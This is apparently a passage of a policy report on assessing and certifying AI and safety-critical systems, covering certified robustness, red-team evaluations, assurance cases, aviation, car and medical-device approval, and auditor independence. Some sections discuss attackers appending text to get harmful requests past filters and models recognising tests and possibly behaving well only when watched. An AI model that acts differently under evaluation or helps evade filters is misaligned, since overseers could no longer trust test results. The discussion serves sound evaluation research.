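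Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change the system can withstand. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *pA* the probability of the most common answer and *pB* the probability of the runner-up. Φ is the function that gives the share of a normal bell curve below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If someone changes the picture by a distance *r*, the worst that can happen is that the leader's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *r*/σ) while the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + *r*/σ). The leader stays ahead until the two are equal, which happens at the radius

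*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

If σ is 0.5, *pA* is 0.9 and *pB* is 0.1, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value in the picture. On a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 could change a single colour value in one pixel by 64% of its range. If the attacker instead changed all of the roughly 150,000 values in a typical test picture equally, each would change by less than half of one of its 255 brightness steps. The guarantee covers both attacks and every other change of the same total size, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

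The certificate does not cover changes larger than 0.64, and snow on a stop sign, a sticker or a slightly different camera angle usually changes a picture by much more than that. It also does not show that the answer is correct. If the network consistently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the method will certify that wrong answer as stable. Each certificate applies to only one picture, so a car would have to repeat the calculation, with a large number of noisy copies, for every new view of the road.

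The certificate is also partly statistical, because the developer estimates *pA* from samples and accepts a small chance of error. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 100,000 copies give the same answer, the developer can conclude only that fewer than about 7 in 100,000 would differ, by the same reasoning as for the failure-free miles. This limits the radius to about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. More noise would allow a larger radius but make the pictures harder to recognise.

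In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set, against changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) raised this to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise that the method adds to each picture. For the other 29%, the system's answer was either wrong or not stable enough for the method to guarantee it.

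Guarantees are harder to establish for text, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee for one narrow case, in which an attacker adds characters to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. A program removes the end of the request piece by piece and runs the filter on each shortened version. If the filter recognises the original request as harmful, the program will also catch that request with any addition up to a set length, because one of the shortened versions is the original. The guarantee does not hold if the filter misses the original request or if the attacker rewords it. Repeated checks also give the filter more chances to reject a harmless request.

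### Why passing an evaluation says little about a general-purpose model

The formula for failure-free trials assumes that the trials resemble later use. A mile of city driving is a fair sample of a robotaxi's work, but general-purpose models have no equivalent, because people use them to write software, discuss their health, plan crimes and do things no tester has thought of.

Suppose an assessor sends a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. The assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that the model would answer fewer than one in 1,000 requests chosen in the same way. This is weak protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would do better by learning from each refusal and using tricks the assessor did not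 test.

A successful attack proves that the model can do something dangerous, but failed attacks may only show that the testers lacked the skill, time or tools to succeed. An evaluation report is therefore more useful if it states who the testers were, how long they tried and what help they had.

A clean test result is even weaker evidence of safety when the assessor has limited access to the model. Many outside assessors can only send requests to a model and read the replies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this rules out some of the best methods. An assessor with access to the weights can search much more efficiently for inputs that cause harmful behaviour. The assessor can also train a copy a little further to find out whether the model still has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide. Other important evidence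 is outside the model. Without the training data, for example, an assessor may be unable to tell whether a model solved a test problem or had seen the answer before.

Researchers with access to every number in a model can still explain only part of what it does. An assessor who has the weights but no good method for analyzing them may learn less than a skilled tester who can only send requests. But if two equally skilled assessors both find no problems, the one with more access has given better evidence of safety.

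Models can also recognise tests. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each at random, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 92%. Both did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on ordinary chats. Models have become much more capable since then, so people may no longer be better at this.

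A model that recognises a test might behave as it usually does, or it might behave well only because it is being tested. An assessor cannot tell which from good behaviour in that test alone. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced pollution only then. The laboratories measured accurately, but their results did not reflect the cars' emissions on the road.

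Suppose a model passes 10,000 trials, but the assessor fears that it would hide bad behaviour whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised 90% of them, only the other 1,000 trials would be evidence of its normal behaviour. The upper limit on its failure rate would then be about 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. If it recognised all of them, the trials would set no limit. The assessor rarely knows what percentage the model recognised, so more trials of the same kind may not help. Records of real use after release avoid part of the problem, but by then the public is exposed to the risk.

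### A short assurance case and where it can break

The warehouse robot shows how an assurance case combines these kinds of evidence. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) proposes such cases because existing safety standards for machinery specify precautions for ordinary software but not for machine learning. One of the paper's examples is an infrared camera that detects workers by their warmth. The applicant's main claim might be that in this warehouse, the robot fails to stop for a worker at most once in 10,000 encounters.

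| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The camera system detects a worker in the robot's path | 30,000 trials with no misses | The same 20 people took part in every trial |
| The robot stops in time after a detection | Brake tests and a calculation of stopping distance | The robot carries a heavier load than in the tests |
| The warehouse resembles the test site | A site survey and a rule on work clothes | A worker leaves the cold store in an insulated jacket |
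| The robot runs the software that the assessor tested | Software records | The supplier installs an update overnight |

The main claim could be false even if all the evidence in the table is genuine. If thick jackets hide body heat, the camera may miss the same worker every time, however well it detected the 20 people in the trials. Repeated trials with the same people are not independent, so 30,000 of them can provide much less information than the formula assumes.

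The first claim is also ambitious. Adler and Klaes report that common image classifiers make a mistake in between one in 10 and one in 1,000 cases, even after developers take many of the usual precautions. The strictest level of a leading safety standard allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. The applicant might try to meet this limit by adding a second detector. If each detector misses one worker in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if half of each detector's misses happen because a pallet hides the worker from both, the combined system will miss at least one in 200. The applicant therefore needs evidence that the detectors fail for different reasons, which is much harder to collect than evidence about either one.

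A gap in the argument can be more serious than a weak piece of evidence. None of the four claims covers a person lying injured on the floor, whom the camera might not recognise as a worker. In a similar example from Adler and Klaes, engineers overlook certain moving objects, such as bicycles in an open yard, and design a robot that avoids them badly. The applicant usually writes the assurance case and tends to include the dangers it already knows about. An independent assessor should therefore spend time looking for missing claims. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise want opponents to challenge the argument as well as check the evidence.

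Waymo decides whether a new version of its software is "safe enough" before releasing it, using a safety case (an assurance case about safety) that claims an "absence of unreasonable risk". It then uses its crash figures to check whether this process works, but does not treat them, though favourable, as proof that a new version is safe enough. Somebody still has to decide which risks are unreasonable, and a formal argument can only make that decision visible.

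### The programme for provable guarantees

Some researchers want stronger guarantees than any collection of tests can give. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers design systems from the start so that they can be proved to meet a *safety specification*, which states which effects on the system's surroundings are acceptable. The proof also requires a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect those surroundings. A *verifier* then checks that the system's actions will satisfy the specification if the world model is accurate. In a warehouse where robots work alongside people, the world model would describe how both move, and the specification might limit the probability of a collision to one in a million per shift.

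The case for mathematical proofs is strongest for AI systems that are more capable than the people who test them. Such a system might recognise a test and behave differently, but this would not affect a valid proof. The system could even write the proof itself, because a small, well-understood program can check each step regardless of who wrote it. An assessor would then need to trust the checker, the world model and the specification, but would not need to understand billions of weights. The British government's research agency ARIA has backed this approach with a £59 million programme.

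Critics mostly accept the logic of safety proofs but doubt the model of the world they rely on. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, while the threats people worry about arise in a physical world too complicated to describe or measure in enough detail. A proof that a robot cannot injure anyone would have to account for worn brakes, spilled oil and people who behave unpredictably. Some safety requirements are also hard to specify. "No collision" is easy to write in mathematics, but nobody has a formula for "does not manipulate the user". Better automated provers would speed up the verifier's work but would not solve either problem.

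Supporters can answer that a model need not be exact. If it uses the longest plausible stopping distance and the fastest plausible walking speed for a worker, the proof will hold for all milder cases. Engineers already use such margins for bridges. The method works well when people know the worst case, which is harder to establish for a system that talks to millions of strangers. A cautious model can also make the system useless, as when a robot stops every time someone walks past at a safe distance.

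Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a compromise that requires less new mathematics. They would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler *guards* that engineers can verify by established methods. The warehouse robot could have a pressure-sensitive bumper that cuts the motor whenever it touches something. If the robot also moves slowly enough, an assessor can show that a collision will not cause serious injury, whatever the neural network does.

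Guards are harder to build when they must interpret their surroundings. A guard that keeps a car from hitting a cyclist must recognise the cyclist, and will probably need machine learning of its own to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby would add further layers that use different sensors and methods, so that no single mistake causes a crash, but the system's safety then depends again on whether the layers fail independently. A chat assistant's guard would have to distinguish a nurse's question about a lethal dose from a poisoner's, even though the two may use the same words.

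## How are aircraft, cars and medical devices that use machine learning approved?

Aircraft, cars and medical devices had to meet safety laws long before any of them used machine learning. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure for electronic systems with a safety function in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. Engineers list the situations in which the product could injure someone and rate the danger of each. The most dangerous situations require stricter development methods, and an independent body checks that the company has met the standard. This procedure works well for software that people wrote and can explain, but regulators in all three industries have had to adapt it for neural networks, which nobody can explain in the same way.

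### How DO-178C accounts for every line of code

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and American and European regulators accept it. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Higher levels have more objectives and require someone other than the developer to check more of the work.

Suppose an aircraft must warn its pilots if it is below 500 feet with its wheels up. The company records this as a high-level requirement, breaks it down into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and writes the code. It also records which requirement each part of the code fulfils and which tests check it. An assessor can then trace requirements to code and code back to requirements. If a requirement has no code, the work is unfinished, and the company has to explain or remove any code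 that has no requirement.

The tests must also exercise the code. At level C, they must run every statement at least once. Here, a single test with a low aircraft and raised wheels would do that. Level B also requires a test in which the warning stays silent. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: low with wheels up, low with wheels down, and high with wheels up. If some code never runs, either the engineers missed a test or the code contains a function that nobody requested.

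*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains why neural networks do not fit this scheme. The code that runs a network consists of simple arithmetic, and the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which a training algorithm sets. Nobody can say which requirement a particular weight fulfils. Nearly every input also runs all the code, so a company could meet the coverage rule with one randomly chosen test and learn almost nothing about the network.

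A neural network with fixed weights can satisfy the standard's assumption that the same input always produces the same output, as Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that neural networks violate this assumption, but engineers can repeat any test on a fixed-weight network and get the same answer. The harder problem is that they cannot work out from the design what the network will do with an input they have not tried.

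Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to certify simple networks under the existing rules. They treat the trained network as a low-level requirement, which a programmer then turns into code. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, where failures have only minor effects, so the company does not have to trace the weights to anything. This reading of the standard is reasonable, but it works only because level D requires so little. The problem returns at level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study of a network that recognises airport signs, found no relevant measure of how thoroughly tests covered the network.

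### What aviation regulators want instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants companies to account for data and training as carefully as they account for code. It calls this *learning assurance*. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a company must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that its data represent them. It must record how it produced each version of the model and estimate how well the model will perform on new data. It must also show that the model behaves the same way on the aircraft's smaller computer as it did on the powerful computers used in training.

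Gariel and colleagues at the autonomous-flight company Xwing applied similar ideas to a camera that detects other aircraft. Ideally, an independent party would collect the final test images. At a minimum, they should come from different flights than the training images, since two pictures taken seconds apart may be almost identical. Gariel and colleagues also warn against relying on one average score. A company might tolerate more misses in rare, less dangerous conditions, but it should show that the camera works well when another aircraft is very close.

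If an assessor finds that the camera misses white aircraft against clouds, they can use these records to check whether the training data included enough images like that. But the assessor can't point to a faulty line of code or be sure that more pictures will fix the problem. The evidence is still statistical, and tests alone cannot establish the failure rates that the most critical aircraft systems require. EASA has therefore said it will initially refuse machine learning in components at levels A and B. It also began with systems that learn from labelled examples before use and do not change in flight.

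The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual products instead of general guidance. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The pilot makes the decision, so the system is only level D. The company described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could show compliance. Existing procedures can therefore accommodate a neural network, but the case is little guide to how they would handle one that pilots could not safely ignore.

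Companies want one set of rules because an aircraft approved in Europe usually has to fly in America too. A joint committee of two standards organisations, EUROCAE and SAE International, has worked on a common standard since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the planned publication date. At the time, the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. The first edition covers only networks that stop learning before use, at levels C and below. It leaves out information security and human factors. In late 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

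The FAA also has doubts about the draft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the standard focuses too much on how companies develop a model and too little on the finished model. It wants direct evidence of, for example, the model's expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. A company with excellent training records could still produce a poor network, so the FAA is right to want evidence about the finished model as well as its development.

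EASA's binding rules are unfinished too. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025, partly to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March, and the agency still had not responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA also published draft guidance on more advanced automation, including systems that operate with no person present.

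Researchers are already looking at level A. In a report the FAA sponsored but has not adopted as policy, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, imagine an aircraft that uses three cameras to steer itself to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Instead of tracing each line of code, the company would argue that the system has three "overarching properties":

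- *Intent* means that the company has correctly described what the system should do.
- *Correctness* means that the system does this in all foreseeable conditions.
- *Innocuity* means that anything else the system does is harmless.

Innocuity replaces the check for unrequested code, and it is probably the hardest property to show for a network with undiscovered behaviour. The approach produces a kind of assurance case. Paul and colleagues consider it promising but say it needs more work before companies can use it.

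### European and American cars

A carmaker needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new model in the European Union. A *technical service*, an assessor that the authority has designated, tests sample vehicles and examines the carmaker's documents. If the authority approves the model, every other member state must accept the decision. The carmaker then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type, and the authority checks the carmaker's production.

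American carmakers certify their own vehicles. They attach a label to each car stating that it meets federal safety standards, and they don't need the government's permission to sell it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys and tests some cars, investigates defects, and can order a recall. ISO would call the label a declaration, though American law calls it certification.

The difference matters more when software drives the car. The American standards were written for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and do not test whether a car can drive itself safely. A driverless car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet them without any federal check of its driving. California and some other states require permits, but federal regulators mostly act after something goes wrong. Waymo, for instance, issued its recall over construction zones after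 its cars had driven into them.

This approach lets companies improve their products quickly and has produced the large record of driverless miles discussed in the previous section. European approval doesn't guarantee that manufacturers are honest either. Volkswagen's diesel cars had type approval despite containing software designed to cheat emissions tests. Since 2020, EU law has let the European Commission test cars already on the market and fine makers up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules.

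### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It was first published in April 2020. It requires a company to write a safety case explaining why its product is acceptably safe, and an independent assessor checks whether the argument and evidence are good enough. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test.

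Older standards mostly tell engineers which methods to use at each level of danger. Adler and Klaes point out that these standards do not state how effective each software method should be. This makes it hard to decide which new methods for machine learning would be equally good. UL 4600 avoids this problem by letting companies choose their methods and defend the choice.

The standard contains long lists of topics and common mistakes to keep companies from overlooking dangers. These include faulty sensors, poor maintenance and people who behave unpredictably around the vehicle. A company must address each required topic or explain why it does not apply. This makes it easier for the assessor to spot gaps, but the lists can't include every danger.

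The company must also keep checking its safety case after release. Suppose the company claims that its car stops for at least 9,999 out of 10,000 school buses with flashing lights. If it finds that the car drove past five of the first 10,000, the claim is probably false, even if nobody was hurt. The company should then correct the car or the safety case.

UL 4600 gives assessors a lot of discretion, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same case. It also lets the assessor work for the company, provided they are sufficiently independent of the development team, so a company can claim to follow UL 4600 without a third party having checked the product. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the aviation committee nevertheless drew on UL 4600 for its own standard.

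### The UN rules on automated driving

Many countries outside North America base their type approval on United Nations regulations and recognise one another's approvals. The first UN regulation on cars that drive themselves, Regulation 157, took effect in January 2021. It initially covered lane-keeping systems that drive at up to 60 kilometres an hour in motorway traffic and require a driver to be ready to take over. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 kilometres an hour and allowed lane changes.

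Under Regulation 157, the approval authority or its technical service audits how the maker manages safety during development and use, and examines the maker's analysis of what could go wrong. It also checks the results with its own tests, including drives on a test track and on public roads. The car must record when the system was in control and when it prompted the driver to take over, so that investigators can establish whether the driver or the system was driving before a crash.

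In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft regulation for a much wider range of automated vehicles, including driverless ones, and the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations was due to vote on it in June. The draft requires the maker to provide a safety case, and assessors must examine it, audit the company's safety management and test the vehicle. The maker must also monitor its vehicles on the road and report safety problems. The main difference from UL 4600 is that the company cannot choose an employee to make the final judgement, and an authority can refuse approval.

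### How an approved medical device can change

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most medical devices that carry significant risk can go on sale. For many of them, the maker has to show that the new device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. By January 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI.

A maker normally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A program that could improve every few months with new data would therefore need repeated applications or quickly become outdated. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes described in the plan without applying again.

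In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for a three-part plan for updating a device's program. The first part describes the planned changes. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test it and release the update, including the results the program must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

A hypothetical program looks for bleeding in brain scans of adults so that radiologists can read urgent scans first. The approved plan lets the maker retrain it on more adult scans from the same types of scanner. The maker keeps a separate test set of 400 scans with bleeding and 1,600 without. A new version must detect bleeding in at least 368 of the 400 scans (92%) and wrongly flag at most 128 of the 1,600 others (8%).

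| Proposed change | Test result | Can the maker release it under the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on 20,000 more adult scans | 376 bleeds found, 112 false alarms | Yes |
| Retrain on a different set of adult scans | 384 bleeds found, 160 false alarms | No, because there are too many false alarms |
| Use the program for children | 376 bleeds found, 112 false alarms | No, because the FDA authorised it only for adults |

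The second version finds more bleeds than the first, and some radiologists might prefer it. The maker still cannot release it, because it raises more false alarms than the maker and the FDA agreed in advance to accept. The change for children is not allowed however well the program does on this test, which contains only adult scans. For that change, the maker would need new evidence and a new application.

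The FDA does not examine each update before release, so it has to trust the maker to follow the plan, although it can inspect the maker's records later. The plan also has to prevent an inadequate version from passing by luck. A version whose true detection rate is only 90% has about a 10% chance of finding at least 368 bleeds in a test of 400. If the maker tries ten such versions and their results are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will pass. An assessor should ask how many versions the maker can try and how often it must use new test scans.

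Small permitted changes could also add up. American law limits this in one case. When another company wants to show that its device is equivalent to one with a change plan, it must compare its device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan.

### When the certified version no longer exists

The simplest way to keep a certificate accurate is to forbid changes. Both aviation regulators began with networks that stop learning before use. Gariel and colleagues explain that if a network learns in flight, the aircraft is relying on a version that nobody has verified. Even a new computer on the aircraft can require more work, and EASA expects the company to analyse the effects of the change and decide which parts of the assessment to repeat.

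Cars receive software updates too often for authorities to repeat the whole approval every time. Under UN Regulation 156, an authority certifies a carmaker's procedures for managing updates, and the certificate lasts up to three years. The carmaker assesses each update and asks the authority to extend the car's approval if the update affects something the approval covers. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on the carmaker to recognise which updates affect the approval.

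The FDA's plan is stricter in one respect, because it limits the result as well as the procedure. It works best when the maker can predict what kinds of changes it will want to make and measure their effects, which are both difficult if the system keeps learning by itself. Fresz and colleagues describe a proposal for *dynamic certification*, in which the assessor permits particular uses in particular settings, then tests the system and revises those permissions as it learns. A delivery robot might start on quiet pavements and be allowed onto busy streets once it has done well. But the assessor would need to work continuously, and a robot allowed onto busy streets could later become worse at handling them.

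A certificate can also become outdated even when the software stays the same. If a hospital buys a new type of scanner, the brain-scan program may miss bleeds it would have found in images from the old scanner. EASA advises aviation authorities to ask how companies will detect changes in data and falling performance after release. Freezing the software makes it easier to identify the approved version, but someone still has to check whether the approval suits current conditions.

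### What general-purpose AI lacks

Assessors in these industries usually know what the product is for. The Collins network recommends an altitude, and the brain-scan program looks for bleeding in adults. If the maker wants to add a use, the regulator can treat that as a change to the product. A general-purpose model has no comparable limit on its uses. A change control plan could cover a few of its measured abilities, but the developer could not list all the behaviour an update might affect.

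Engineers also understand the hazards of these products better than those of general-purpose AI models. They know many of the ways in which an aircraft can lose height or a car can hit a pedestrian, so they can trace each one back to a component that might cause it. Neural networks can also fail in unfamiliar ways, but the resulting harm is often the same. The developer of a general-purpose model has to consider fraud, dangerous medical advice, cyberattacks and harms that nobody has yet described.

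Engineers learn partly from accidents. In aviation, investigators independent of the maker and the airline can collect wreckage and flight recordings, and they publish their findings. Regulators can then change the rules for every maker. EASA wants AI systems on aircraft to record data for the same purpose. General-purpose AI has no established equivalent of these independent investigations. METR, for example, depended on OpenAI for its evidence about the attack on Hugging Face.

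Aviation authorities, European vehicle authorities and the FDA can also keep a product off the market until its maker has provided enough evidence. This power puts the burden of proof on the company. EASA refused to consider level A neural networks without having to show that one would cause a crash. The power does not help if authorities use it badly, as the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX showed. As of December 2026, neither American federal law nor EU law required a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before release.

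## Does it matter who chooses and pays the assessor?

Companies usually choose and pay their own assessors, which gives lenient assessors an advantage. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits that the state's High Court had introduced in 1996. Every year, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

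The system had strict safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

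The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the usual system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
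- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Even a modest rate of re-checks can catch an auditor who cheats repeatedly. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of being re-checked and an auditor invents the results of ten visits, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will be re-checked.

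Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories under the usual system. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had put 73% of their readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

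The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the reformed group. Some cheating continued, as auditors in the reformed group put 39% of their soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

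The factories in the reformed group also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% fall. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a few factories under the usual system had extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest values, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

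This pattern matches the way the regulator punished factories, which gave the dirtiest ones the most to lose from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the incentive mattered, but every factory in the reformed group got this change at the same time. The researchers also argue that the parts support one another. If factories can still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency despite the re-checks. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money without reporting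 more accurately. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the whole package but weaker evidence for random assignment or pooled funding alone.

Gujarat's regulator approved reforms based on the study in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funded the research. Factories still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and software assigns the auditors at random, so a factory can no longer use the fee to reward a favourable report.

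### How much of this applies to AI?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries, although they believe every market for outside audits has the same conflict of interest. They cite research on credit ratings with similar findings. In one study, two agencies rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business to lose.

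The re-checks would be the hardest part of the reform to copy, because two competent AI assessors may disagree about which test to run, whereas two people measuring the same chimney with the same equipment can expect similar results. Re-checks would work best for narrow claims, such as whether the essay-marking program gives lower marks for dialect. A second assessor could easily repeat that test, but would find it much harder to repeat a judgement that a company's safety culture is sound.

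Random assignment also works better in a large market. Gujarat had 42 audit firms and hundreds of factories in the first year of the experiment. Suppose instead that five frontier developers were each randomly assigned one of four qualified assessors every year. Each developer would have a one-in-four chance of keeping the same assessor the next year, and every assessor would expect to work with every developer again before long. An assessor also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in fields where auditors face this problem, such as finance.

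Finally, an AI developer can decide which models, logs and staff an assessor sees, whereas a factory cannot easily hide its chimney. Even an assessor with no financial ties to the developer may therefore depend on it for nearly all the evidence.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap homemade silicone gel instead of the gel it had declared to its certifier. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reports that PIP sold nearly a million implants with defective gel. About 30,000 women in France and tens of thousands elsewhere had them, and more than 18,000 of the women in France had them removed.

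European law required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system, and let PIP choose which one. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, which carried out 13 checks at PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach. TÜV announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008 in advance and never had the implants inspected, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). PIP hid the homemade gel during the annual checks. The fraud came to light in March 2010, when the French medicines agency inspected the company, whose implants were rupturing unusually often (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*).

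PIP's purchase records could have exposed the fraud years earlier. The company bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, and in 2004 it bought none. The European court had relied on a German court's account that TÜV never inspected business records, but French courts found that the auditors had access to the purchase figures. TÜV's subcontractor had said that it checked PIP's raw-material records, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019).

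The criminal courts convicted PIP's executives of fraud and recognised TÜV as one of the victims (Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*). PIP was insolvent, so many women sought compensation from TÜV. The European court held in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine products or read business records. But the body had to be alert, and had to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device did not comply with the rules. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law.

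French courts then spent years deciding whether TÜV should have noticed the fraud. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, but France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned a ruling in TÜV's favour in October 2018. In February 2021, the Aix court became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. It reasoned that comparing gel purchases with implant production would have led to unannounced checks, which would have exposed the fraud (Cour d'appel (2021)).

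In May 2023, the Cour de cassation overturned all or part of several appeal rulings in the PIP breast implant case and sent the case to a court in Lyon. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) presents the decisions as one more step in an open dispute, while Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that the court had definitively confirmed the liability of TÜV, the certifier. The rulings help to explain why these accounts differ, because much of the disagreement was about dates. Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023) faults an appeal court for requiring unannounced visits only from September 2006, when the missing purchases in 2004 were already a warning. Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 299* (2023) faults another for tracing the effects of TÜV's failings back to April 2001, before the fraud began.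 In two 2024 rulings, the court again held that the certifier could be liable (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

TÜV Rheinland argues that PIP deceived everyone with a sophisticated fraud and that TÜV's job was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants. The second point describes the rules fairly and shows how little a management-system certificate can reveal about a product. The courts did not find in any of these rulings that TÜV knew of the fraud or was lenient with PIP to keep it as a client. The case shows that an assessor with permission to make surprise visits may never make one. Commercial pressure could explain that, but so could routine or misplaced trust.

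### The Boeing 737 MAX

Many of the people who assessed the Boeing 737 MAX were Boeing employees. The FAA lets large manufacturers appoint some of their own staff to check designs on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to a 2020 report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

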